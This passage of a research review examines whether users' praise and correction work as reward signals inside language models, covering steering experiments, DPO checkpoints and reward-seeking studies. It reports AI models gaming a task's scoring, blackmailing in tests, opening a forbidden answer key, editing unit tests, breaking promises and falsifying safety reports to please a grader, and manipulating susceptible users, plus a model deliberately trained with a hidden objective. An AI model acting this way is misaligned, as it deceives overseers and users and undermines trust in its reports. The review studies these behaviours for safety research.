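Repeated rejection comes second, as we would expect if correction registers as something bad. But praise scores higher than neutral conversation, and on a scale from punishment to reward it should be at the opposite end from rejection. Perhaps the direction partly responds to any remark about the model. The exact gap between praise and neutral conversation may not mean much, because the praise score comes from only 20 items, which Tagliabue and colleagues wrote to check the effect of addressing the model as "you".

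Steering along the pain direction made the model much more likely to choose a harmful action. Tagliabue and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, after extra training to stop it denying that it has feelings, a choice between a button that deleted the user's poems and photos of their children and a button that did nothing. The model never chose the harmful button without steering, but it did so 13% of the time when steered along a random direction and 75% of the time when steered along the pain direction.

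This behavior apparently arises because the direction disrupts how the model weighs consequences, not because the model is trying to escape something unpleasant. When offered a button described as relieving its pain with no downside, the steered model pressed it 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. When asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts.

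Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 first choices across 140 conversations where the user gaslighted, insulted or dismissed it. So although hostile words raise the model's activity along the direction, they did not produce the change in behaviour that strong steering did. Hostility might still affect choices less extreme than deleting a family's photos.

According to a critique released with a modified version of another model, Qwen3.5-4B, the direction only shows that a text is about pain, whoever is in pain. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested this on three other models and found that sentences about the speaker's own pain moved the models' activations about twice as far along the direction as matched sentences about someone else's. If the direction tracked only the topic, both kinds of sentence would move the activations about equally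 far.

Ferrara's second test gave weaker evidence for a personal pain signal. It used 20 insults and threats, in versions addressed to the assistant, a coworker or the user. The version aimed at the assistant clearly had the strongest effect in only 15 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In most of the later layers, harm to other people had a stronger effect. So the direction carries some information about whose pain it is, but whether it responds most to harm aimed at the model depends on the layer.

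Ferrara also asked models what had changed while they were being steered. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials, although a simple classifier could almost perfectly distinguish pain from sadness using the model's activations. A chat model's account of how praise or criticism affects it is therefore weak evidence about these signals, whether it reports an effect or denies one.

### Emotion vectors and reward neurons

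Anthropic researchers had found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In two of their results, cited by Jhaveri and colleagues, steering the model toward desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72% and its rate of gaming the way a task was scored from 5% to 70%. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in two small open models. They had models write stories about characters feeling each emotion, then recorded the activations. The main dimension along which the emotions differed correlated with people's ratings of how positive or negative each emotion is. The correlation reached 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 in Claude. They didn't test whether steering along this dimension changes behaviour. A model needs to represent characters' emotions to predict stories well,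 so finding these directions doesn't by itself suggest that models treat praise as a reward.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for individual neurons (single numbers within a layer) instead of directions. They found that fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons were enough to predict, before a model began its answer, how likely the answer was to be right. Switching off the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one early layer at a time cut a model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across four layers. Switching off random neurons barely affected accuracy. Other neurons, which they call "dopamine neurons", reacted when a reasoning step made success more or less likely.

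The reward here is a correct answer, which the neurons predict from the problem and the model's own reasoning, though the names suggest a reward system like the brain's. Xu and colleagues didn't study users' approval, and they say they have only preliminary evidence that the neurons cause the model's success.

Researchers have studied traces of preference training inside models since at least 2023, when Luke Marks and colleagues coined the term *learned feedback patterns* for patterns in activations that a model acquires during RLHF. They trained classifiers to estimate from a model's activations what feedback a text would have received. These patterns concern how a rater would judge an answer, so a model could have them without responding in any special way when a user says "well done".

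### From a user's disapproval to behaviour

Jhaveri and colleagues come closest to tracing how an ordinary user's words change one of these signals and, through it, the model's behaviour. They rebuilt Han and colleagues' welfare axis in Gemma-3-27B and separately measured frustration and desperation from the model's activations. When the user repeatedly rejected the model's answers, all of these measures moved toward distress without any steering. The welfare axis moved most when the rejected answers were to ordinary requests. So a user's disapproval can move a signal of the kind that reinforcement learning uses, at least in a model that is unusually prone to distress.

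The signals didn't closely match the model's language. On the impossible puzzles, where Gemma wrote its most frustrated replies, the internal measure of frustration didn't change significantly. The desperation measure rose most in conversations with a user in crisis, which involved no rejection.

They were a better guide to when Gemma would misbehave, for example by opening the forbidden answer key. An increase of one standard deviation in frustration or desperation raised the odds of misbehaviour by about 31%, after taking account of the number of rejections. Seven rejections raised the frustration measure by 1.2 standard deviations. If frustration were really the cause, this would account for about half of the rise in misbehaviour from 49% to 65%, measured in log-odds:

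$$\frac{1.2\times 0.27}{\log\frac{0.65}{0.35}-\log\frac{0.49}{0.51}} \approx 0.49$$

But when Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma toward desperation without rejecting its answers, misbehaviour fell slightly, from 45% to 41%, and steering in a random direction had the same effect. They steered the model only slightly, so this is only weak evidence that the signal doesn't affect misbehaviour. Something else, such as the model's evidence that its methods keep failing, could also cause both the signal and the misbehaviour.

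A better test would leave the rejections in place and hold the signal at its normal level. If Gemma then stopped opening the answer key, the signal would be part of the cause.

The evidence on praise is much less complete, because none of these studies shows that a user's praise moves an internal signal that then changes the model's behaviour. Tagliabue and colleagues directly measured how praise affects a signal, but they found only a score close to zero on a direction built to detect pain, and they didn't test whether this changed what the model did next. Even a clear effect might not come from preference training, since base models already contain the welfare axis and the pain direction. Preference training could still make such a signal influence a model's choices more, but testing this would require comparing checkpoints of the same model.

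## At which stage of training positive and negative text begins to guide choices

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, compared four checkpoints of one open model, OLMo-2-32B, to find out when its choices begin to depend on the valence of its earlier text and activations. They didn't test praise or correction. But preference training can turn praise into a reward only if it connects good and bad with what the model chooses, and they looked for such a connection before and after DPO.

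### Two zones and a choice

Each conversation uses two meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The model gets twelve user messages, six for each zone. Each message names the zone, as in "You are now in Zone K7", and asks for a few sentences about the model's present experience there. Berg and Kaiser pick one zone at random and steer the model toward a positive or negative state while it reads that zone's messages and writes its replies. They don't steer it in the other zone. Then they switch the steering off and ask which zone the model would like to continue in.

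Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 448 short first-person passages used to find the steering direction. Half were about contentment, absorption in a task, relief or serenity, and half were about distress, frustration, weariness or dread. The direction is the difference between the two halves' average activations, after removing the ten activation patterns that varied most among 96 neutral passages. The steering dose $d$ runs from −1 (fully negative) to 1 (fully positive), and a full dose is about the strongest at which the model still wrote coherently.

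OLMo wrote about birdsong and lush greenery when steered positively, and about a silence "so heavy it feels like it's crushing my chest" when steered negatively.

Berg and Kaiser measure preference by the *choice margin*,

$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

where $p_S$ is the probability the model gives to the name of the steered zone and $p_U$ the probability it gives to the other. A margin of zero means no preference, and a margin of 1 means the model is 2.7 times as likely to name the steered zone.

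### The words and the cache

Steering can affect the later choice in two ways. One is through the text, since a model that has described a zone as terrifying can read that description when it chooses. The other is through stored activations. When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer calculates two lists of numbers for it, called a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier token's value. Software saves the keys and values in a *key-value cache* to avoid recalculating them for every new token. Berg and Kaiser add their direction at the middle layer, which changes the keys and values in the layers above it. Those changes stay in the cache after the steering stops.

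They can remove them by running the same transcript through the model again without steering. The new cache, $c_{\text{uns}}$, depends only on the words, while the original one, $c_{\text{orig}}$, also contains traces of the steering. That gives two measurements:

$$\text{effect of the words} = m(c_{\text{uns}}), \qquad \text{hidden effect} = m(c_{\text{orig}}) - m(c_{\text{uns}})$$

In 300 conversations with the finished OLMo model, OLMo favoured the zone more as the steering became more positive. Some of that preference disappeared when the model read the same words afresh.

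The hidden effect might still depend on odd wording the steering had caused. To test this, Berg and Kaiser used a second design in which OLMo wrote all its descriptions without steering, and they applied the direction only while building the cache. The text was then identical at every dose, and the hidden effect was about as large as before. In one of these conversations, a full positive dose raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, and the probability of the steered zone, counting only the two zone names, rose from 86% to 97%. The model picked the same zone both times, so a clear change in the margin can leave the choice unchanged.

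The hidden effect was robust in five of the seven models, namely OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. It wasn't in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

As a control, Berg and Kaiser repeated the fixed-text experiment with 24 random directions of the same length, which had much smaller effects in OLMo, centred near zero. They also tried three directions with an ordinary meaning (indoor or outdoor, large or small, fast or slow), and these moved the choice less than valence did in the five models. When they asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*, the effect of valence reversed. If steering had only made a zone's name easier to produce, the model would have given that name in answer to both questions.

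### Four checkpoints of one model

Ai2, the research institute that makes OLMo, releases copies of the model from each stage of its training. Berg and Kaiser used the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after DPO, and the finished model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The finished model wrote the transcripts under steering, and each version then processed the same transcripts with and without steering. There were 80 conversations for each version.

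For both effects, they fitted a straight line of margin against dose and compared the slopes. As a hypothetical example, a slope of 0.5 would mean that going from a fully negative to a fully positive dose multiplies the odds of the model favouring the steered zone over the other by 2.7. With a slope of 2, the same change would multiply the odds by 55.

Both slopes were small in the base model, grew after supervised fine-tuning, and rose markedly during DPO to near their final size. The last stage of training slightly reduced the hidden effect.

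The valence direction hardly changed during training. Berg and Kaiser built it separately at each checkpoint and found a cosine of 0.995 between the base model's direction and the DPO model's, an angle of about five and a half degrees. It turned by only about one degree between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where the effect on choice grew most. Using each checkpoint's own direction gave essentially the same slopes. So the base model could already represent positive and negative states, and later training made its choices depend on them more. Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their functional welfare axis.

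The effect of the words matters more than the hidden effect for the question of praise, because a user's "great job" reaches a chat model only as text, like the transcripts that each checkpoint reread without steering. The same positive and negative sentences influenced the model's choice more after DPO than before. This change appears at the stage where the reward-signal explanation would predict it.

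### Is the base model just bad at the question?

People in stories usually leave terrifying places, so a base model given descriptions of a terrifying zone and a delightful one should predict quite well which one the speaker will pick. If text prediction explains the choices, the small effect in base OLMo is surprising. One possible reason is that the model didn't handle the question properly. The question is a chat message that calls for only the name of a zone. If a base model gives both names a tiny probability and most of the probability to other text, the margin compares two unlikely continuations and may be a poor measure of preference.

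Base OLMo had some exposure to this format. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that the last part of the base model's training included some instruction data. Still, a fairer test would put the choice in a form that suits a text predictor, such as a story about a traveller that stops just before she names the zone she wants to stay in.

This objection applies much less to the step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, since a fine-tuned model has learned to answer such questions. There the larger worry is that DPO makes models more decisive about nearly everything. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked models 22,267 factual questions and measured the lead of the most likely first token over the runner-up:

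| Model family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning on checkable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.78 | 2.02 |
| Zephyr (7 billion parameters) | 1.59 | 1.47 | 3.85 | – |

DPO widened the lead by 21% in Tülu 3 and by 160% in Zephyr. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a related change in Zephyr, whose average uncertainty about the next token fell by 26% between supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

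The same thing could inflate Berg and Kaiser's slopes. Write the margin in one conversation as $m = a + bd$, where $b$ is the slope and $a$ is the preference the model would have without steering, perhaps because it likes one label better. If DPO multiplies every gap between log-probabilities by $k$, the margin becomes

$$k\,m = ka + kb\,d$$

and the slope grows by a factor of $k$, although valence counts for no more than before relative to everything else. Dividing the slope by the spread of $a$ across conversations would remove $k$, because the spread grows by the same factor. Berg and Kaiser compare only the raw slopes, so their result can't show how much of the rise is specific to valence.

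General sharpening probably doesn't fully explain the stronger effect. In Tülu 3, which uses nearly the same recipe as OLMo 2, the lead kept growing through the final stage of reinforcement learning, while the hidden effect in OLMo shrank slightly during that stage. An increase of 21% would also be too small to turn a weak effect into a strong one. But an increase like Zephyr's could explain much of it, and nobody has published the corresponding figure for OLMo-2-32B on the zone question.

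A smaller problem is that the finished model wrote all the transcripts. Its style is closer to the DPO checkpoint's than to the base model's, and a model may respond more strongly to text like its own. Having each checkpoint read descriptions written by people would settle this fairly easily. The result also comes from a single family of models, and so from one DPO run.

### Descriptions of places, and whose visit it was

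Even if DPO did strengthen the pull of positive text, the text in this experiment describes places and doesn't judge the model's work. A model might learn to prefer a pleasant zone to a frightening one simply by learning to give answers that fit the conversation. A correction such as "That's wrong" doesn't offer the model a second zone to move to. The descriptions also appear in the model's own replies, while praise appears in the user's message, and this difference can matter. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with the value axis, a word that DPO had rewarded raised the signal when it was in the model's answer but hardly at all when it was in the prompt.

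Berg and Kaiser give a more direct reason for doubt. They rewrote the fixed transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones, steered the model during the passages about her visits to one of them, and then asked the model to choose for itself. If the steered state worked as a reward or punishment for the model, its own visits should affect its choice more than hers. On their main measure, which combines the "continue" and "avoid" questions, steering during Maya's visits had 1.08 times the effect of steering during the model's own visits in OLMo, 1.01 times in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 times in Llama-3.1-8B. Other wordings of the question gave ratios between 0.64 and 1.22, and no model consistently gave more weight to its own visits.

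When the model and Maya both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than Maya's did. Steering Maya's visits had 88% as much effect on OLMo's choice as steering its own, and 80% as much on Qwen2.5's. But the model's predictions of what Maya would choose depended more on her visits than on its own, so the model seems to give extra weight to the experience of whoever is choosing. Berg and Kaiser also asked about a third person, Sam, who had been to neither zone. Steering changed the predictions about Sam at least as much as it changed the model's own choice.

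The induced state therefore works rather like a hotel review, which can influence even readers who have never stayed there. Berg and Kaiser similarly conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone. These tests cover only the hidden effect in finished models, but visible words should have a similar effect, since a description of Maya's terror gives anyone a good reason to stay away.

A closer test of praise would replace the zones with two kinds of task. The user would praise the model's work on one, chosen at random, and criticise its work on the other, then ask which task it would like to continue with. Running this test on the same four checkpoints would show whether DPO changes how strongly the user's judgement influences the model's choice, as well as how strongly a pleasant scene does. Berg and Kaiser suggest extending the design to tasks, though not to praise.

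### Who judged OLMo's answers

DPO needs somebody or something to choose between answers, and for OLMo that was another language model. Ai2 based the training of OLMo-2-32B closely on the recipe for Tülu 3. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o did slightly better than the other language models tested as judges. For OLMo 2, the developers collected answers from a pool of about 20 models and from early versions of OLMo. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The developers used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one from the rest.

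These labels came from GPT-4o rather than directly from people, though they may reflect human tastes because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to suit human raters. The result therefore shows at most that learning from a model's ratings can lead a language model to use positive and negative text to guide its choices. It can't show that learning from human praise, or even from human choices, has the same effect.

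Berg and Kaiser mention that such ratings might strengthen the effect of pleasant and unpleasant text on the model's choices because the model learns during DPO to associate positive representations with preferred outputs. This would make sense if the preferred answers in OLMo's data were warmer or more confident than the rejected ones, which somebody could check because the data are public. The model may instead have just become better at following the conversation, and so used the descriptions more.

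The timing alone isn't enough to choose between these, because a lot changes at once. *Where do LLM values come from*, an analysis of a smaller Olmo model, found that the values the model expressed also changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

An experiment on a different ability shows how to get further. For *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In OLMo-3.1-32B, this ability was absent in the base model and after supervised fine-tuning, and first appeared after DPO. The researchers then went back to the fine-tuned checkpoint and trained it in several ways. The score below is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, in percentage points:

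| Further training of the fine-tuned checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| More supervised fine-tuning, on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the correct labels | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 |

The direction of the preference matters, since reversing the labels made the model worse. But shuffled labels, which contain no preference, still raised the score by 12 points, so nearly half of the improvement didn't depend on which answer was better. Training on any single type of data also helped somewhat, even types with no obvious connection to injected thoughts, so DPO can evidently produce abilities that no judge was rewarding.

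The same controls would suit the zone experiment. If training on shuffled labels strengthened the effect of positive and negative descriptions on the model's choices as much as training on correct labels did, the change would have little to do with preference, let alone reward.

### Removing a negative state

In their last experiment, which they ran only on the finished OLMo model, Berg and Kaiser let the model control the steering. The model first wrote two ordinary replies, then two under an unexplained "adjustment". It then got two tools, one that applied the adjustment to its next reply and one that cleared it. Eight more rounds followed, with the adjustment on by default from the second.

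OLMo cleared the adjustment on about 35% of turns with full negative steering and about 21% with half that strength, compared with about 7% with random directions and 4–5% with positive steering. In one conversation, it cleared a negative adjustment in the same reply where it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

The difference from random directions is large, but unlike the zone test, this test can't separate the effect of words from that of hidden activations. The model could see its own earlier replies and may have cleared the adjustment because those replies read badly. The steering was also active while the model decided, and a push toward frustration could make talk of problems and resets more likely without the model trying to escape anything. In Tagliabue, Dung and Berg's work on the pain direction, steering made a model less likely to press a button that promised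 relief, which is another reason for caution.

Berg and Kaiser also cite an experiment by Black and Bloom that is more relevant to correction. Two Qwen3 models could use tools to steer themselves along directions for states such as calm, anxiety and focus. They ordinarily didn't do so during tasks, but sometimes did when a simulated user repeatedly rejected their work. This at least links a user's disapproval to a model changing its own state, though a model might also do this because it is portraying a character who wants to calm down after a bad day.

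### The comparison with animals

Researchers who study reward in animals use a similar method, called conditioned place preference. They give an animal a drug in one of two chambers and later see which chamber it prefers without the drug. Berg and Kaiser argue that a training explanation doesn't count against their models. DPO may have taught OLMo to link positive representations with preferred outputs, they write, but we explain reinforcement in animals the same way, and nobody takes that as a reason to deny that an animal has a stake in how it feels. They add that their results leave open whether the models experience anything.

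The comparison is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the behaviour is "only" learned, but it is less convincing as evidence that words work as rewards. An animal receives its food or drug, whereas a model trained with DPO never receives the label. A rat's own visits to a chamber also shape its preference in a way that another rat's visits presumably don't, while the model's visits and Maya's affect the model's preference in the same way.

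Animals will also work to get a pleasant drug, but OLMo showed little sign of similar behavior. After full positive steering, it chose to apply the adjustment again at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations. Models that had received no steering tried the tool in 10%, and chance could easily produce that difference. If these states resembled a response to users' comments, we would expect OLMo to act on criticism but not to seek compliments.

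## Whether models act on beliefs about what a grader rewards

Praise could influence a chat model even if praise has no built-in link to reward. A modern chat model never receives its score as input during training, but it has learned from many papers, news articles and forum posts that companies train models like it by grading their answers. It could therefore take "great job" as evidence that its last answer would have scored well, and write the next one in the same way.

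For this to happen, the model must act on what it expects a grader to reward and treat the user's praise as a clue to what the grader likes. Researchers have tested the first condition in some detail but have hardly tested the second.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the first tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor that watches a released model. The CoinRun agent that always went right earned plenty of reward, but it wasn't reward-seeking in this sense because it didn't represent a grader. The definition includes models that please graders only to avoid retraining,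 as well as models that value graders' approval for its own sake.

The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes a simple example. A user asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

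Telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers is an unreliable way to test whether it seeks reward, because capable models can become suspicious. In one of Højmark and colleagues' trials, a model decided the stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. In another, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so a reward-seeking model can look loyal to users.

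To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that all described the same fictional facts. Most of these facts concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as the choice between building a Python list in one line with a *list comprehension* and building it over several lines with a *for-loop*.

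They trained two copies of each model. One copy learned from about 4,600 documents that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers comprehensions, and from as many again that users prefer loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs, and the difference between them is the *grader gap*:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as using comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. The subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that always used comprehensions would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

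The documents must describe a second authority because models guess one party's tastes from another's. In early experiments, the documents described only one authority, and the results were about the same whichever authority it was. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it. When the documents give users and the grader opposite preferences, that assumption can no longer explain why a model follows the grader.

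The documents never describe how AI models behave, because a model could imitate such a description. This omission makes text prediction a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a network trained on text about reinforcement learning might still predict that an AI system would write whatever its grader rewards. How the gap changes during training is therefore more informative than its size in one model.

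To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right authority every time on short Python problems. But on the other three sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two disagreed. Højmark and colleagues think this version had learned its role poorly, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Still, the method is least reliable for users, the authority that matters most to the question of praise.

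### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to cover three style features and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

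On average, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero and changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader gap was clear on the short Python problems but uncertain on some of the other tasks.

The growth might instead occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The small gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and European law would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this explanation and several others separately and found that none adequately accounted for the growth, though the evidence comes from a single training run.

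A second experiment replaced programming style with honesty. To complete a coding task, the model needed a particular editing tool, but it could get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It could keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish the job. The table shows how often the early and late checkpoints broke the promise:

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
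|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. After learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it learned from any documents. After learning that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more than 90% of the time. The early checkpoint became more honest in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty, which made it more prominent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a company's safety reports, gave a similar pattern.

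In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats lying as a failure. It then considered how the grader would judge the task and predicted that the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) would fail if it kept its promise. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then broke the promise.

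Models don't always write down their thoughts about graders. In another set of tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which steering against the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The last experiment used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems scored by unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. This kind of reward hacking doesn't have to involve reward-seeking, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests from habit, without any idea of what a grader rewards. But after this training, the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python problems rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, and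 from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the models also adopted the programming style the grader favoured.

Training on automatic scores can therefore make a model respond more to what it believes a grader rewards. None of these experiments isolates the effect of preference training, in which the scores represent people's judgements.

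### A model trained to please reward models

An earlier experiment at Anthropic comes closer to preference training because its grader is a reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models liked, even when users wouldn't want it.

Researchers first trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented errors in how reward models score answers. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the errors. They left the other five out of this training and removed fine-tuning examples in which those could have applied.

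The model began to exploit the five held-out errors as well. One of them was a supposed preference for poems that end by discussing themselves. The later training had not rewarded such endings, so the model must have been using what it had read in the documents. When the team repeated the training without the documents, the model exploited such errors much less.

In another test, the prompt included a description of a new reward-model error. The model received four unrelated news articles and one reporting that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, the boxes that chatbots use to display programs. It then answered a question about one of the unrelated articles, such as how a new solar panel worked. After training, it sometimes put part of the answer in a pointless code block. To check whether it had simply learned to follow any preference it read about, Marks and colleagues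 also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. The model followed reward models' preferences more often than those of the other groups, and the difference grew during training.

Two of the comparisons are better evidence about ordinary preference training than the finished model is. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already gone through Anthropic's usual post-training, yet it showed almost no particular tendency to please reward models on the news-article test, even after reading about the 52 errors. If preference training routinely taught models to act on beliefs about their reward models, Haiku should have started exploiting the errors once it knew about them. However, Haiku was a small model, and Højmark and colleagues found that models can recall such facts when asked but fail to use them in a task. A newer model might respond differently.

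Preference training can teach this behaviour when developers design it to. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They paired answers that exploited many of the errors with answers that exploited few, and labelled the first kind as preferred. The trained model also exploited the held-out errors. Fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone generalised less well, so contrasting them with worse answers seems to have helped.

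They also found a feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, that appeared when the model exploited quite different reward-model errors, such as by recommending films or giving numbers needless decimal places. The same feature was also active when the model read the documents describing those errors. This suggests that the model had connected its habits with what it had read about reward models, rather than learning each habit separately.

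Marks and colleagues distinguish pleasing reward models from sycophancy towards users. Suppose someone praises a soup recipe and asks for another. A model that tailors its answers to the user would suggest a similar recipe, while one that tailors its answers to the invented reward models might add chocolate, regardless of what the person had said about the first soup.

### Graded tasks and ordinary conversations

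Some sceptics accept that models can act on beliefs about graders but doubt that they seek reward in every setting. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Yet some people who use the model every day for tasks such as discussing a program's design, where there is no answer key to copy, say they never see it cheat. A model that looked for a way to cheat at everything would be of little use for such work.

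Sceptics think a model learns to recognise *graded episodes*, self-contained tasks with a clear goal and a score at the end. In their view, it pursues the score in those tasks and behaves more like an ordinary assistant elsewhere. Similarly, people guess at an exam's marking scheme but don't look for one in a chat with a colleague.

The sceptics also distinguish pursuing reward from having habits that reward instilled during training. If a model is pursuing approval, it should change its behaviour when it learns that the behaviour no longer earns approval. Many chat models have verbal mannerisms, probably because an automatic judge favoured them in training. When a user explains that these are irritating, the model may agree, explain why, and keep using them. A model pursuing this user's approval would try to stop. Though anecdotal, this is a fairly good example of what the learned-response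 explanation predicts.

The late o3 checkpoint, by contrast, kept or broke the same promise depending on what it had learned about the grader, which a fixed habit can't explain. Models may therefore have both fixed habits and a more flexible response to graders. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They suggest a model might use rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only when a task resembles its training.

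How far the flexible kind extends into everyday use remains in dispute. Some programmers report that models regularly cheat on ordinary coding work, especially when they run for hours without supervision. In those cases, the lack of supervision could matter more than any resemblance to an exam. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a model the same long task with and without a visible score, and with and without a person checking in.

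There is also some evidence that expecting an automatic grader affects more than how a model pursues a score. In an early experiment, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B along the difference between prompts promising that a script would verify the answer and prompts promising that a person would evaluate it. Steering toward the script made the model more violent in fictional scenarios and less agreeable when it answered everyday questions. Neither change would obviously help an answer pass a script's check, so the model may have adopted a different character instead of working out what would score well. But the prompts also differed in the grading criterion, which was correctness for the script and general quality for the person, and this probably accounts for part of the effect.

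If the change of character is real, praise might do the opposite of what the grading route predicts. "Great job" sounds like something a person would write, so it could be a sign that the model is in an ordinary conversation rather than a graded task. The model might then think less about scores. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### A user's "well done" and a grader's score

In most of these experiments, the grader was a program. Unit tests scored the two Redwood models, and Højmark and colleagues' documents described an automatic code grader. Anthropic's experiment used a simulated reward model with invented errors. A user's "well done" differs because it comes from someone who usually has no part in scoring the model, and it may reflect politeness more than the quality of the answer.

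The o3 results also suggest that a model can learn to distinguish users from the grader. As training went on, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users. Such a model has less reason to value a user's praise for its own sake, and would treat it mainly as evidence of how the grader will score its work. One user's praise is decent evidence of this if people's ratings determine the reward, but weak evidence if the reward depends on whether code passes unit tests.

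Models can infer one party's preferences from another's. One model worked out its leadership's preferences from a European law, and it could presumably work out a grader's from a user's praise. Højmark and colleagues designed their method to remove such inferences, so their results can't show whether models make them from praise.

When user feedback is the reward, models can learn to behave in ways aimed at getting more of it. In simulated conversations, models trained to win positive feedback learned to recognise the few users who responded well to manipulation, and manipulated only them. But because the feedback was itself the reward, the models did not need to treat approval as evidence of how some other grader would score them.

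No published experiment appears to test whether a model treats a user's approval as evidence of what a grader rewards. The contrastive method could be adapted to find out. One copy of a model would learn from invented documents that graders usually agree with users' compliments, and the other would learn that graders usually give complimented answers low scores. In both cases, users would sincerely like the answers they praised. A user would then praise one of two equally good answer styles, chosen at random, and ask an unrelated question.

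A model that treats praise as evidence of its score should keep the praised style in the first copy and drop it in the second. A model that acts only to please the user, or has only learned to repeat whatever was praised, should keep the style in both. Running the test on a base model and on checkpoints from before and after DPO would show whether preference training strengthens the effect.
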